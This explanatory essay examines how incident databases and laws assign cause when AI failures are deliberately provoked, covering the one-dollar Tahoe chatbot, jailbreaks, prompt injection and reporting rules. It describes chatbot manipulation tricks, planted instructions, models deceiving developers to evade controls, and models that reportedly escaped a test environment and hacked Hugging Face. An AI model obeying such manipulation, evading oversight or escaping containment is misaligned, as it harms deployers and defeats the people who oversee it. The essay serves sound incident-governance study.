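# Assigning Cause and Intent When AI Failures Are Deliberately Provoked

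## What a provoked failure is and who takes part in it

A provoked failure is harmful or unwanted behaviour by an AI system that someone's deliberate input helped cause. The input may come from a chat user, an outsider who hides instructions in a web page, or a tester who sets a trap. Organisations that record AI incidents have to decide whether to include such an event, which party caused it and whether anyone meant it to happen.

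In December 2023, software engineer Chris Bakke used the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Bakke instructed it to agree with anything the customer said, then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe on a budget of one dollar. HotHardware's *Car Buyer Hilariously Tricks Chevy AI Bot Into Selling A Tahoe* quotes the reply: "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies." Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot into 'selling' him a Chevy* reports that the Tahoe model sold for over $76,000 and that the dealership did not honour the bargain.

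The developer is the organisation that built or trained the model or system. This case had two developers. OpenAI made the model, and Fullpath, which sells marketing software to car dealers, built the chatbot on top of it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, which here was the dealership. The provoking party is whoever supplies the input that draws out the failure, in this case Bakke. The dealership was also the harmed party, though it suffered only some embarrassment and the loss of the chatbot, which Fullpath switched off for that site.

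Even this simple case has an odd record in the AI Incident Database. *Chevrolet Dealer Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1* lists General Motors as developer, deployer and harmed party, and includes ChatGPT, a product, among the deployers. The description mentions a user's crafted prompt, but the user is not listed in any of the three roles, and the machine-assigned codes list the AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional.

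A BMW dealership's chatbot in Toronto also made an offer that the business did not want to honour. It offered a customer too much for his car, and the dealership withdrew the buy-back offer, then honoured it after the press took an interest. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) mentions no provocation. A fix that stops pranksters may do nothing for a customer who asked an honest question, so anyone who wants to learn from the two events needs to know that a user deliberately provoked one of them.

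### Four situations

Some users want the harmful output for its own sake, such as instructions for a crime or abusive material about a real person. They usually use a jailbreak, an input written to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as "misuse enablement" because the restrictions being bypassed are often meant to protect other people. The user knows what the request is for and usually knows that it is forbidden. The developer and deployer know that such attempts happen, but may learn of a particular one only from their logs or a complaint. The person harmed tends to be someone outside the conversation. Misuse does not always involve a failure, though. Atherton and McGregor (2026) point out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that a deepfake can serve a scam even when the tool that made it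 worked as designed.

Bakke belongs to a different group, the users and journalists who want to show that a chatbot can be made to produce bad output. So does Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician who was trying to trace a missing parcel in January 2024 and began testing the limits of the delivery firm DPD's chatbot. It swore and wrote poems criticising the company. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) lists the harm as damage to the firm's reputation. Journalists do the same thing professionally. When Microsoft gave testers early access to its Bing chatbot in February 2023, a New York Times columnist drew out an alter ego called Sydney, which behaved like a moody teenager, according to Fortune (2024).

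In this situation the provoking party has a strong reason to publish, and the company may learn of the failure only when the public does. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, got an automated alert about unusual traffic on a Sunday, moments before an employee passed on a tweet about the prank.

A transcript alone may not show whether a user was playing a prank or wanted the goods. Colin Fraser, another user of the Watsonville chatbot, posed as a manager at the dealership and got the price of a Chevrolet Trax lowered from $18,633 to $17,300, with a weekend at a resort included. The chatbot offered to close the deal on the spot, The Decoder reports. Fraser posted the result online, but a fraudster could have typed the same words and told no one, and at that price a busy salesperson might have let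 the deal through.

An attacker can also provoke a failure through material that the system reads. Prompt injection here means instructions that a third party plants in a web page, an email or a document so that the model acts against its user or deployer. It works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel and has no dependable way to tell text it should summarise from text it should obey. Only the attacker knows about the planted instructions. The user has asked for something ordinary, and NIST observes that the attack often harms the user, for instance by causing the model to pass on private information from the conversation.

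The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's own definition, which depends on whether untrusted text is joined to a developer's trusted prompt, so a user's own message can qualify. NIST likewise distinguishes "direct" prompt injection by the user from "indirect" injection by a third party. Bakke's instruction would probably count as direct injection. "Jailbreak" fits it poorly, because nobody trained ChatGPT specifically to refuse to sell cars for a dollar; keeping to car business was the dealership chatbot's job. For assigning cause, the useful distinction is who wrote the words, because the user is the provoking party if they wrote them and a bystander or victim if a stranger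 planted them.

Testers, finally, create the conditions on purpose. They know more than anyone else involved about what they set up, what they hoped to see and how many times they tried. Their tests normally don't harm outsiders, because a competent tester keeps the consequences inside the test. Some tests do much more to provoke a failure than others. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had one of its chatbots run a shop for a month, and the chatbot lost over $200, gave stock away and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. This was an experiment, but the task was an ordinary one, not a trap. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025) treats it as an event with direct economic harm.

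At the other end, researchers design evaluations to bring out deception. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law exempts deception inside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). So whether developers must report a model's conduct can depend on who arranged the circumstances.

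### Cause, intent, blame and prevention

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. For example, the one-dollar reply would not have appeared without Bakke's instruction, if Fullpath had built on something less general than ChatGPT, or if the dealership had never put a chatbot on its site. The test identifies causes but does not rank them, so it settles little in a provoked case, where the provocation and the system are both but-for causes.

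Editors at the AI Incident Database ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system's action, output, omission or authority. They use this test only to check that the system mattered to the event. Atherton and McGregor warn that a system can be "implicated" in this sense without being solely responsible, and that developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users may share responsibility.

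A contributing factor is a condition that made the harm possible or more likely without being named its main cause. The label "powered by ChatGPT" on the Watsonville chat window is a good candidate. According to Business Insider, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, noticed the label while browsing for a car and asked the chatbot for a computer program to see how general it was. White's screenshots went viral, and many other people came to try tricks of their own. The DPD case is harder to classify because the OECD's summary attributes the swearing to a software update but also reports that Beauchamp, the customer, was testing the chatbot's limits. A coder who may enter only one main cause has to list either the update or Beauchamp's testing as a contributing factor.

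A model's disposition is its tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, as distinct from one provoked act. A single screenshot is weak evidence of it. Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and reported that 99% of them failed, which leaves about thirty that worked. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused such requests and insisted on talking about cars.

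That count comes from a vendor and gives a rate per attempt. The rate per person could be much worse, since by Horwitz's account people kept trying for hours, and a persistent user needs to succeed only once. People also succeeded in different ways. White simply asked for code, Fraser impersonated a manager, Bakke rewrote the chatbot's instructions, and others got it to recommend a Tesla. This variety suggests that the chatbot was easy to manipulate in general, not that it gave one freak reply. Horwitz's other defence is that real shoppers never behave like this. That may be a good reason to expect little harm in normal use, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would respond to the next person who tries to provoke it.

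Causing a harm, intending it, being to blame for it and being best placed to prevent it are separate matters, and each may involve a different party. Bakke helped cause the chatbot's reply and certainly intended it, but may not have intended any harm to the dealership. Blame depends on what each party knew and what care it owed. Reasonable people will disagree about whether to blame Bakke for the mischief or the dealership for giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. It is clearer that Fullpath was best placed to prevent the harm, because it had the logs and could shut the chatbot off. It later added measures against further attempts. When Business Insider called the dealership, a salesperson knew only that there had been some strange activity on the website.

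In a prompt injection, cause, blame and the ability to prevent harm can lie with different people. A user who asks an assistant to summarise a poisoned page is a but-for cause of the resulting harm, but did not intend it and did nothing wrong. The attacker intended the harm and deserves the blame, but will not prevent it and may be impossible to find. NIST's practical advice on prompt injection is for builders, who can design systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it, and restrict what the model can access. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also treats the causes of an incident and the entities responsible for it as distinct factors.

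### Incident schemes and the three main databases

An incident scheme is a set of rules for deciding which events to record and a set of fields for describing each one. Its purpose is to prevent repeat incidents. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) takes aviation as the model, an industry that became safe by archiving and studying its failures, and one in which people report mistakes because they expect the reports to be used for learning instead of punishment. AI companies have little assurance of this. McGregor argues that they have the best information about their own failures but keep it private, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a candid written account of a harm against them. Public databases therefore depend heavily on press reports and other public information.

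McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, which editors then attach to an existing incident or use to open a new one. The database distinguishes incidents, which are alleged harms or near harms, from issues, which are hazards that have not yet led to an incident. A few people do much of the work. The database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, while the next name on the list, after anonymous contributors, has 93.

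The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort about 1,600 incidents, all taken from the AIID's reports, by risk, cause, harm and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* cautions that the team has spot-checked the results but not yet completed a systematic validation study, and advises readers to treat trends as indicative.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, automates nearly the whole process in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). A news service, Event Registry, groups articles about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and write each summary from three of the articles. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the OECD does not independently verify the articles' content.

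All three thus start largely from public accounts, and in a provoked case the provoking party often supplies the first one. The AIID holds eight reports on the one-dollar car. One is Fullpath's defence of its product, and another, GM Authority's *GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1* (2023), takes the story from Bakke's own post on X. To learn who did what, a later coder has to rely mostly on people with a stake in the answer.

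## Whether a provoked failure is recorded at all

Someone has to decide to record a provoked failure before anyone can code it. At the AI Incident Database, an editor makes that decision, and since 1 October 2026 editors have used the second version of Atherton and McGregor's guide. Lawmakers have set their own criteria, and a developer that misjudges them can be fined.

### The test at the AI Incident Database

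The editor asks five questions about a submission. Does it describe a specific event rather than a general risk or trend? Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model? Did the system help produce the harm? Did a person, organisation or other interest suffer harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support the essential facts? If there is no qualifying event, the editor files the material as an issue or leaves it out.

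None of these questions concerns provocation. Editors include documented harm by default, whether it resulted from accident, negligence or malice, so they have no reason to reject an event because somebody wanted it to happen. The question about cause, which editors settle with the but-for test, rarely excludes a provoked failure either. For example, without the chatbot's reply there would be no screenshot to embarrass anyone. Editors do not have to ask whether the harm would have happened without the provocation, so an event can enter the database before anyone has considered how much the user contributed.

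Provoked failures often harm no one, so they tend to fail the guide's test for harm and go unrecorded. Two of the guide's presumptive exclusions fit them closely. One covers benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations that stay inside testing or private drafting and have no consequential use. The other covers proof-of-concept attacks that neither harm anyone nor come credibly close to harming someone outside the demonstration. Editors can set either presumption aside if a source documents a concrete event that passes the tests for cause and harm.

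Near harm requires that the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and that something independent of the system interrupted the chain. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power is near harm, but it usually isn't near harm if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked.

A jailbreak the model refuses is therefore not an incident. Nearly all the attempts Fullpath counted on its dealership chatbot failed, and those would not appear in the database. This is reasonable, since a database that logged every refusal would consist mostly of refusals. But it means nobody can use the database to work out how often a defence works.

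The condition is harder to apply than it is in the robot examples, because Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. Suppose an attacker's hidden instructions lead an AI agent to request a payment, and the employee who must approve it refuses. That employee could count as an outside intervention, like the worker at the power switch, or as one of the system's own safeguards, so editors could reasonably file the event either way.

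### Running four provocations through it

If a user jailbreaks a chatbot into writing instructions for a weapon, reads them and does nothing more, the editor has at most an issue. There is a specific event, a known system and a clear causal role, but no harm. If the user builds the weapon and hurts someone with it, the same conversation becomes part of an incident. The model behaved the same way in both cases, so whether the database records the conversation depends on what the user did next.

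A journalist's provocation is harder to classify. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a false or offensive chatbot response is not an incident without something further, such as a person who relied on it, a disclosure of private information, an unauthorised action or psychological injury. By that standard, the New York Times columnist's conversation with Sydney looks like an issue rather than an incident. But their guide also counts a short-lived injury to reputation as harm, and publishing a transcript can injure a company's reputation. The database is meant to help people learn from failures, so it is odd that someone who provokes a failure can create the qualifying harm by publishing it, when the same failure would go unrecorded if they quietly told the developer.

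The database lists the one-dollar Tahoe as an incident. Under the current guide, an editor could defend that label by citing the dealership's embarrassment, but could also call the case an issue, because a wrong answer that nobody relies on usually counts as an issue or a product error.

The guidance is more precise for prompt injection. A researcher who shows that hidden text can hijack an assistant has found a vulnerability, which counts as an issue. If an attacker uses that vulnerability to get into a real person's account, it counts as an incident. A failed attempt can still count as near harm if a real target was in credible danger and "an external intervention, failed step, or independent circumstance" saved them. So an attack that fails because the attacker mistyped an address may qualify, while one that the assistant's own filter catches probably does not. The two attacks could be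 equally dangerous, and a record of the second would be more useful to anyone who wants to know which defences work.

A laboratory test is not recorded if its consequences stay in the laboratory. It can be recorded once they affect an outsider, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's month-long experiment in which a chatbot ran a shop is a borderline case, because the chatbot lost real money but the money belonged to the people running the test.

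### What the law makes reportable

Other schemes build on the OECD's definition of an AI incident, though it is not itself a law. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, an incident is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The word "use" is unqualified, so it covers use by criminals as well as customers. "Development" can include a test that goes wrong.

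A provoked failure that has hurt nobody may still be an AI hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards make up more than a third of the OECD's monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents. The monitor is also looser in practice than the definition. The only harm listed in the DPD case is to reputation, which the definition does not mention.

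The EU AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident". An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants or score credit, must report within 15 days. They have ten days after a death and two days after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

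The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) starts with a but-for test, under which an incident is causal if the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred without it. The next paragraph narrows this by saying that providers should count only cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and should leave out incidents due to users' "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors".

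A jailbreak could be considered either foreseeable or unforeseeable. Every provider knows that people jailbreak chatbots, so the practice is foreseeable, but a provider could argue that nobody foresaw a particular jailbreak. Treating jailbreaks as foreseeable makes more sense, because otherwise providers would have less to report as their users became more inventive, and regulators would miss the attacks they know least about.

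The exception fits prompt injection poorly. The attacker is not a user of the system, and the person who asked for a summary of a web page did nothing unexpected. So the incident still seems reportable if serious harm follows.

The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. It planned to develop the guidance during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but no final version seems to have appeared.

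The draft leaves out general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Under a separate article, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

American states have set the bar higher. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. Developers of the most capable models must report four kinds of event:

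- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring

The first three require actual harm. For a catastrophic risk, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. It also excludes risk from information a model provides if much the same information is available elsewhere. Jailbreaking a model into repeating a chemistry textbook is therefore not a reportable event, whatever the user meant to do with the information.

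Deception by a model is the only kind of event that developers must report even if no one has been hurt, and only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. An ordinary jailbreak, prompt injection or journalist's provocation does not count, because in those cases a person deceives the model. In practice, the exemption for evaluations matters mainly to developers and the testers they work with.

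How far the exemption reaches depends on the words "this behavior". Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to elicit hacking skill in a controlled environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company, so they conclude that the exemption arguably did not apply. However, they doubt that the breach met the other conditions. The models may have used every means available to solve the task without trying to hide anything, and an event with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm in the statute. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the breach under any of the three laws.

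European law seems to have led to a different answer. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the same breach was reportable under the EU AI Act, though future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents they have had and what they changed in response.

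New York's law differs from California's mainly in procedure. Developers will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, and a first failure to report can cost a large developer up to a million dollars. Members of the public can also report, including users who have provoked something alarming. The law lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so filing a report does not concede cause. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

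### Whether to leave provoked behaviour out

Good testers provoke many failures. If each one were a reportable incident, the most diligent developer would have the worst record, and the easiest way to look safe would be to stop testing. Arnold and Llerena see this danger in any reporting duty that begins only when a company assesses its risks. Unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments, the company gains by skipping them or doing them less rigorously.

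Volume is another reason to exclude provoked failures. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and warn against thresholds so low that reports of doubtful value overwhelm the system. The European Commission also wants the word "serious" to keep authorities from receiving reports that call for no action. Provoked failures would make this problem worse because a tester with a script can repeat an attack thousands of times, and a count of every successful attack would largely measure how much testing people did.

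But leaving out provoked failures means losing early warnings. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A hospital that recorded only injuries would have missed most of the incidents it could learn from. The comparison is imperfect because hospital near misses happen during ordinary work, so their frequency is evidence about that work, while the frequency of failures in a test depends on the tester. Still, a test can show that a failure is possible, and how it happens, before a criminal finds it.

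Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws require a developer to report an event only after establishing that it involved deception and increased catastrophic risk, although establishing this often takes the information a report would supply. They also expect the gap between private and public models to grow. Developers test models that are stronger than any on sale, sometimes with safeguards switched off, so signs of trouble may well appear in tests first.

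Companies can also exploit exemptions. Some American states excused companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted. Kesari (2023), whose work Wei and Heim review, found that companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. An exemption for evaluations "designed to elicit" a behaviour could be exploited in the same way, since the developer both designs the evaluation and states its purpose.

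A separate channel for provoked failures would ease much of this conflict. The AI Incident Database's "issue" category and the OECD's "hazard" category already work somewhat like one, and Wei and Heim suggest that flaws only experts and testers can find may need their own reporting system. Labelling these reports and keeping them separate would preserve the warning without inflating the count of harms. The reports would also have to carry no penalty, or testers would again have a reason to search less thoroughly.

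Whether companies would use a voluntary channel is uncertain. NASA, rather than the regulator, runs one for American aviation, and it has received over two million reports since 1975. When the railways copied it, only 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim think that AI developers, who compete fiercely and share little about their models, may be as hard to persuade as the railways.

### Twelve entries about chatbots and self-harm

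Mengesha and colleagues give an example where these choices change a number. To find out whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous to people in distress, they asked how many conversations per year involved an American user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated how many harmful conversations each one represented.

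It found two full matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. When the researchers read the twelve, they found that only six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were reports of safety tests in which the testers had elicited the harmful responses. The last three were composite narratives, which describe a pattern instead of an event: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a survey of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

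The table applies different rules to the same twelve entries. For comparison, the legal rows assume that each law covered the chatbots and places involved.

| Rule | Individual cases | Safety tests | Composite narratives | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every full match | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Leave out tests only | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Leave out composite narratives only | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
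| AI Incident Database guide, October 2026 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| OECD definition of an incident, read strictly | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| EU serious incident | up to 6 | 0 | 0 | up to 6 |
| California, New York and Illinois | probably 0 | 0 | 0 | probably 0 |

The EU figure is a maximum because suicidal thoughts alone may not count as serious harm to health. The American figure is probably zero because each case involved far fewer than fifty people, and a chatbot that gives a vulnerable person terrible advice has not clearly escaped human control.

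Compared with the two matches for 2024, the count is six times as high if every match is included, 4.5 times without the tests, and three times if only individual cases are included. These numbers are too small to measure a trend reliably. The researchers' program is supposed to return no result when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two.

The OECD monitor's count shrank even more after the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, from eight matches to one individual case for 2024 and from 77 to three for 2025.

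The tests hardly matter if conversations are counted instead of entries. The language model estimated that the twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, up from two the year before. The OpenAI statement and the survey of chatbot characters account for nearly all of that increase. If they contributed 10,000 to 110,000, as the round figures suggest, the other ten entries represent 14 to 25 conversations. The OpenAI statement is doubtful evidence because it reports how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, not how many received a harmful reply.

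The search probably included the tests because of how it works. The question concerns users who seek support, and a tester who plays a distressed teenager is not seeking any. But the program grades an entry only on who was at risk and what harm occurred, not on whether the user wanted support. By default, it also receives only the entry's title, its description and the names of the parties. If an editor did not mention in the description that a tester had provoked the response, the program could not identify the entry as a test.

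Mengesha and colleagues base their conclusion on OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use, not on the twelve entries. They estimate that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which people sought such support tripled from 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation even though total harm grew.

This estimate depends on how often OpenAI's models gave undesired replies in what the company called "challenging" conversations about self-harm. If those were harder than the conversations people usually have, 4 million is too high, but the real number of harmful replies is still likely to be far greater than six. Three tests make no difference to an estimate of that size. The tests matter much more to someone who reads the twelve entries to learn how chatbots fail people in distress, because they make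 up a quarter of the evidence and involved nobody in distress.

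## How databases name the responsible party

After accepting an event, editors fill in fields that name the people, companies and systems involved. A scheme must allow more than one cause and include a role that fits the provoking party if it is to record both the provocation and the system's part in a failure.

### Roles in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database records the developer, deployer, harmed or nearly harmed party, and implicated systems in four separate fields. Each field can hold several names, which editors pick from one shared list of companies, people, products and groups. Atherton and McGregor want editors to enter both a specific name and a reusable class where the sources support it, so that people can search for either. For example, editors would enter "Waymo LLC" together with "Automated driving system developers".

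The provoking party goes in the deployer field, if anywhere, though none of the four fields is meant for it. Atherton and McGregor define a deployer as whoever "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system, and their examples include law firms, schools, users and attackers. Scammers and people who make deepfakes also count. If nobody knows a scammer's name, the editor enters "scammers" instead of "Unknown".

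The definition of deployers used to be narrower. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) quote an earlier version that covered those "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed in the real world". That would include a hospital that runs a chatbot, but not a stranger who jailbreaks it.

The wider definition makes sense when a fraudster clones a voice with an ordinary commercial tool, because the fraudster put the tool to work and there may be no other deployer. It works less well when an outsider provokes a system that a business runs, because the two are then recorded in the same field even if one is the other's victim.

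A researcher who searches the database for deployers to learn which kinds of organisation deploy chatbots that fail will find both car dealerships and romance scammers. Removing individuals won't separate the two, because some attackers are organisations and some legitimate deployers, such as lawyers, are individuals. A researcher looking for attackers must search every class that might contain them, including "scammers", "deepfake creators" and "information manipulation actors". Even then, the search will miss any attacker whom an editor entered by name alone.

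Prompt injection can add more parties to the deployer field. If hidden text in an email hijacks an office assistant, the employer that installed the assistant, the employee who asked it for a summary and the attacker who wrote the email could all qualify as deployers. The field would not show which of them planted the instructions.

The AI Incident Database's website combines the fields into a sentence about who developed a system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. For *Incident 622*, the record of the one-dollar Tahoe, that sentence omits Bakke. Under the current guide, an editor could add him as a deployer because he intentionally used the chatbot. The sentence would then list Bakke and the dealership as deployers of a system that harmed the dealership. That would be correct by the guide's definition but would mislead most readers. An editor following the guide would also move ChatGPT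 from the deployer field to the one for implicated systems.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* concerns Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist tweets. Several of the attached news headlines blame trolls for teaching it to do so. The record lists Microsoft and Tay as developers and deployers, and Twitter users only as the harmed party. That label covers both the users who fed the chatbot its material and those who only read the results. An older set of codes on the same page does include the users' contribution, listing "Twitter users' input" as the data that the system used.

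Each company also has a page listing its incidents by role. The AI Incident Database's *Fullpath* page, for example, lists the Tahoe incident under "Incidents involved as Developer". This is accurate but doesn't show that a user deliberately tricked the product. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating a company's incident count as a measure of culpability. The count may be high because the company sells many products or because editors once used its name too freely.

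### A single main cause

The AI Incident Database displays the MIT taxonomy beside its own fields. The taxonomy's entity field allows only one value for the cause, which records whether AI, a human or something else is "presented as the main cause of the risk". In a copy stored on 26 July 2026, the database's *MIT* page showed 699 incidents under "AI" (71%), 281 under "Human" (28%) and 8 under "Other" (just under 1%).

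Researchers created these categories to sort the risks described in a large set of documents. The wording "presented as" suits that job because the coder has to report what an author thinks could go wrong. An incident, however, has already happened, and its causes may differ from the ones the press emphasised, so when coders apply the categories to news reports, the field partly measures how journalists told the story.

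The value "Human" covers poor choices of training data, malicious design and improper use. An engineer who carelessly trains a recruitment tool on biased data therefore gets the same value as a criminal who clones a child's voice to extort money from the parents. Better testing by the developer might prevent the first harm, while the second requires police work or limits on who can use the tool. The field has no separate value for a person who provokes a failure, so nobody can use it to count provoked failures.

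Many provoked failures also fit "AI", which covers a system's own decisions and actions, such as generating harmful content. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot, the user has used it improperly and the chatbot has generated the content, but the coder can record only one of these facts. The Tahoe and Tay incidents both have the value "AI", so in a chart they look the same as failures that nobody provoked. "Other" can hold ambiguous cases, and perhaps events with two main causes, but it contains only eight incidents, so coders evidently don't use it that way now.

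Another MIT field, which sorts incidents by type of risk, has 283 under "Malicious actors & misuse", almost the same number as under "Human". The automated coder may be using "Human" mainly for deliberate misuse and seldom for a developer's carelessness, although the totals cannot show whether the two groups contain the same incidents. If they mostly do, then most of the developers' mistakes are among the 699 incidents attributed to AI.

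The type of risk does not show whether a failure was provoked either. The Tahoe incident is listed under "lack of capability or robustness" and Tay under "exposure to toxic content". A third category covers attacks on AI systems. Anyone looking for provoked failures would have to search all three and then read the reports.

Recording a single value for the responsible party counts each incident once, so the shares add up to 100% and are easy to compare from year to year. A second field for what triggered the event would keep that advantage and also record the provocation.

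The OECD's monitor puts less emphasis on the responsible party. Its entry on the BMW dealership in Toronto includes a machine-written explanation of why the event qualifies, according to which the chatbot "malfunctioned by offering an incorrect trade-in price". This supports including the event, since malfunction is one of the grounds in the OECD's definition of an incident. The explanation doesn't cover why the chatbot got the price wrong, or whether the dealership or its supplier could have prevented the error.

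### Recording how the failure happened

Some schemes record mechanisms instead of parties. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), also available in the AI Incident Database, describes what a system was for, how it worked and which technical faults contributed to the harm. Annotators can list several faults for one incident, labeling each "known" if it almost certainly contributed or "potential" if it probably did. They support each label with a quote from a news report and can explain their reasoning in a comment.

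Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, illustrate the method with the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The coder readily identifies the system's goal as translation from the reports, then looks up earlier incidents with translation systems. The coder uses these incidents and technical knowledge to infer how the system probably worked, and from that infers two probable faults, distributional bias and limited training data.

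The two levels of confidence are useful because outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI failure. When Pittaras and McGregor had expert coders label about 12% of the database, roughly half the labels were "known" and half were "potential". A scheme with no way to express doubt would have made the guesses look as reliable as the near-certainties.

The most common known fault on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, followed by "unsafe exposure or access", with 47. Labels like these could describe the weakness that Bakke exploited, but they cover only technical faults, so Bakke himself could appear only in the quoted passages or the comments. This suits an engineer looking for something to fix, but is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a fault causes trouble in ordinary use or only when a user tries to trigger it.

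The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, comes closer to recording the provocation. Its taxonomy also has an "entity", but the term refers to whoever suffered the harm, not whoever caused it. On the AI Incident Database, CSET's annotators answer yes, no or maybe to whether the harm can be linked to the technology's behaviour. They also record whether the event was a test or demonstration, whether it was run by developers and researchers or by users, and whether the conditions were controlled or operational, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*.

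These questions would separate a laboratory experiment from a prank on a live website, which the MIT field cannot do. But CSET included them because a test's setting affects how likely it is to harm people, not to find out who provoked a failure. CSET also seems to have been thinking of customers trying out a product, so a coder might reasonably decide that Bakke's prank was not a test.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, separate more of these facts. Their registry holds 487 records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. A record's causal role has one of four values:

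| Causal role | Records |
|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 |
| The AI was the target | 69 |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 |
| Someone only elicited a response | 2 |

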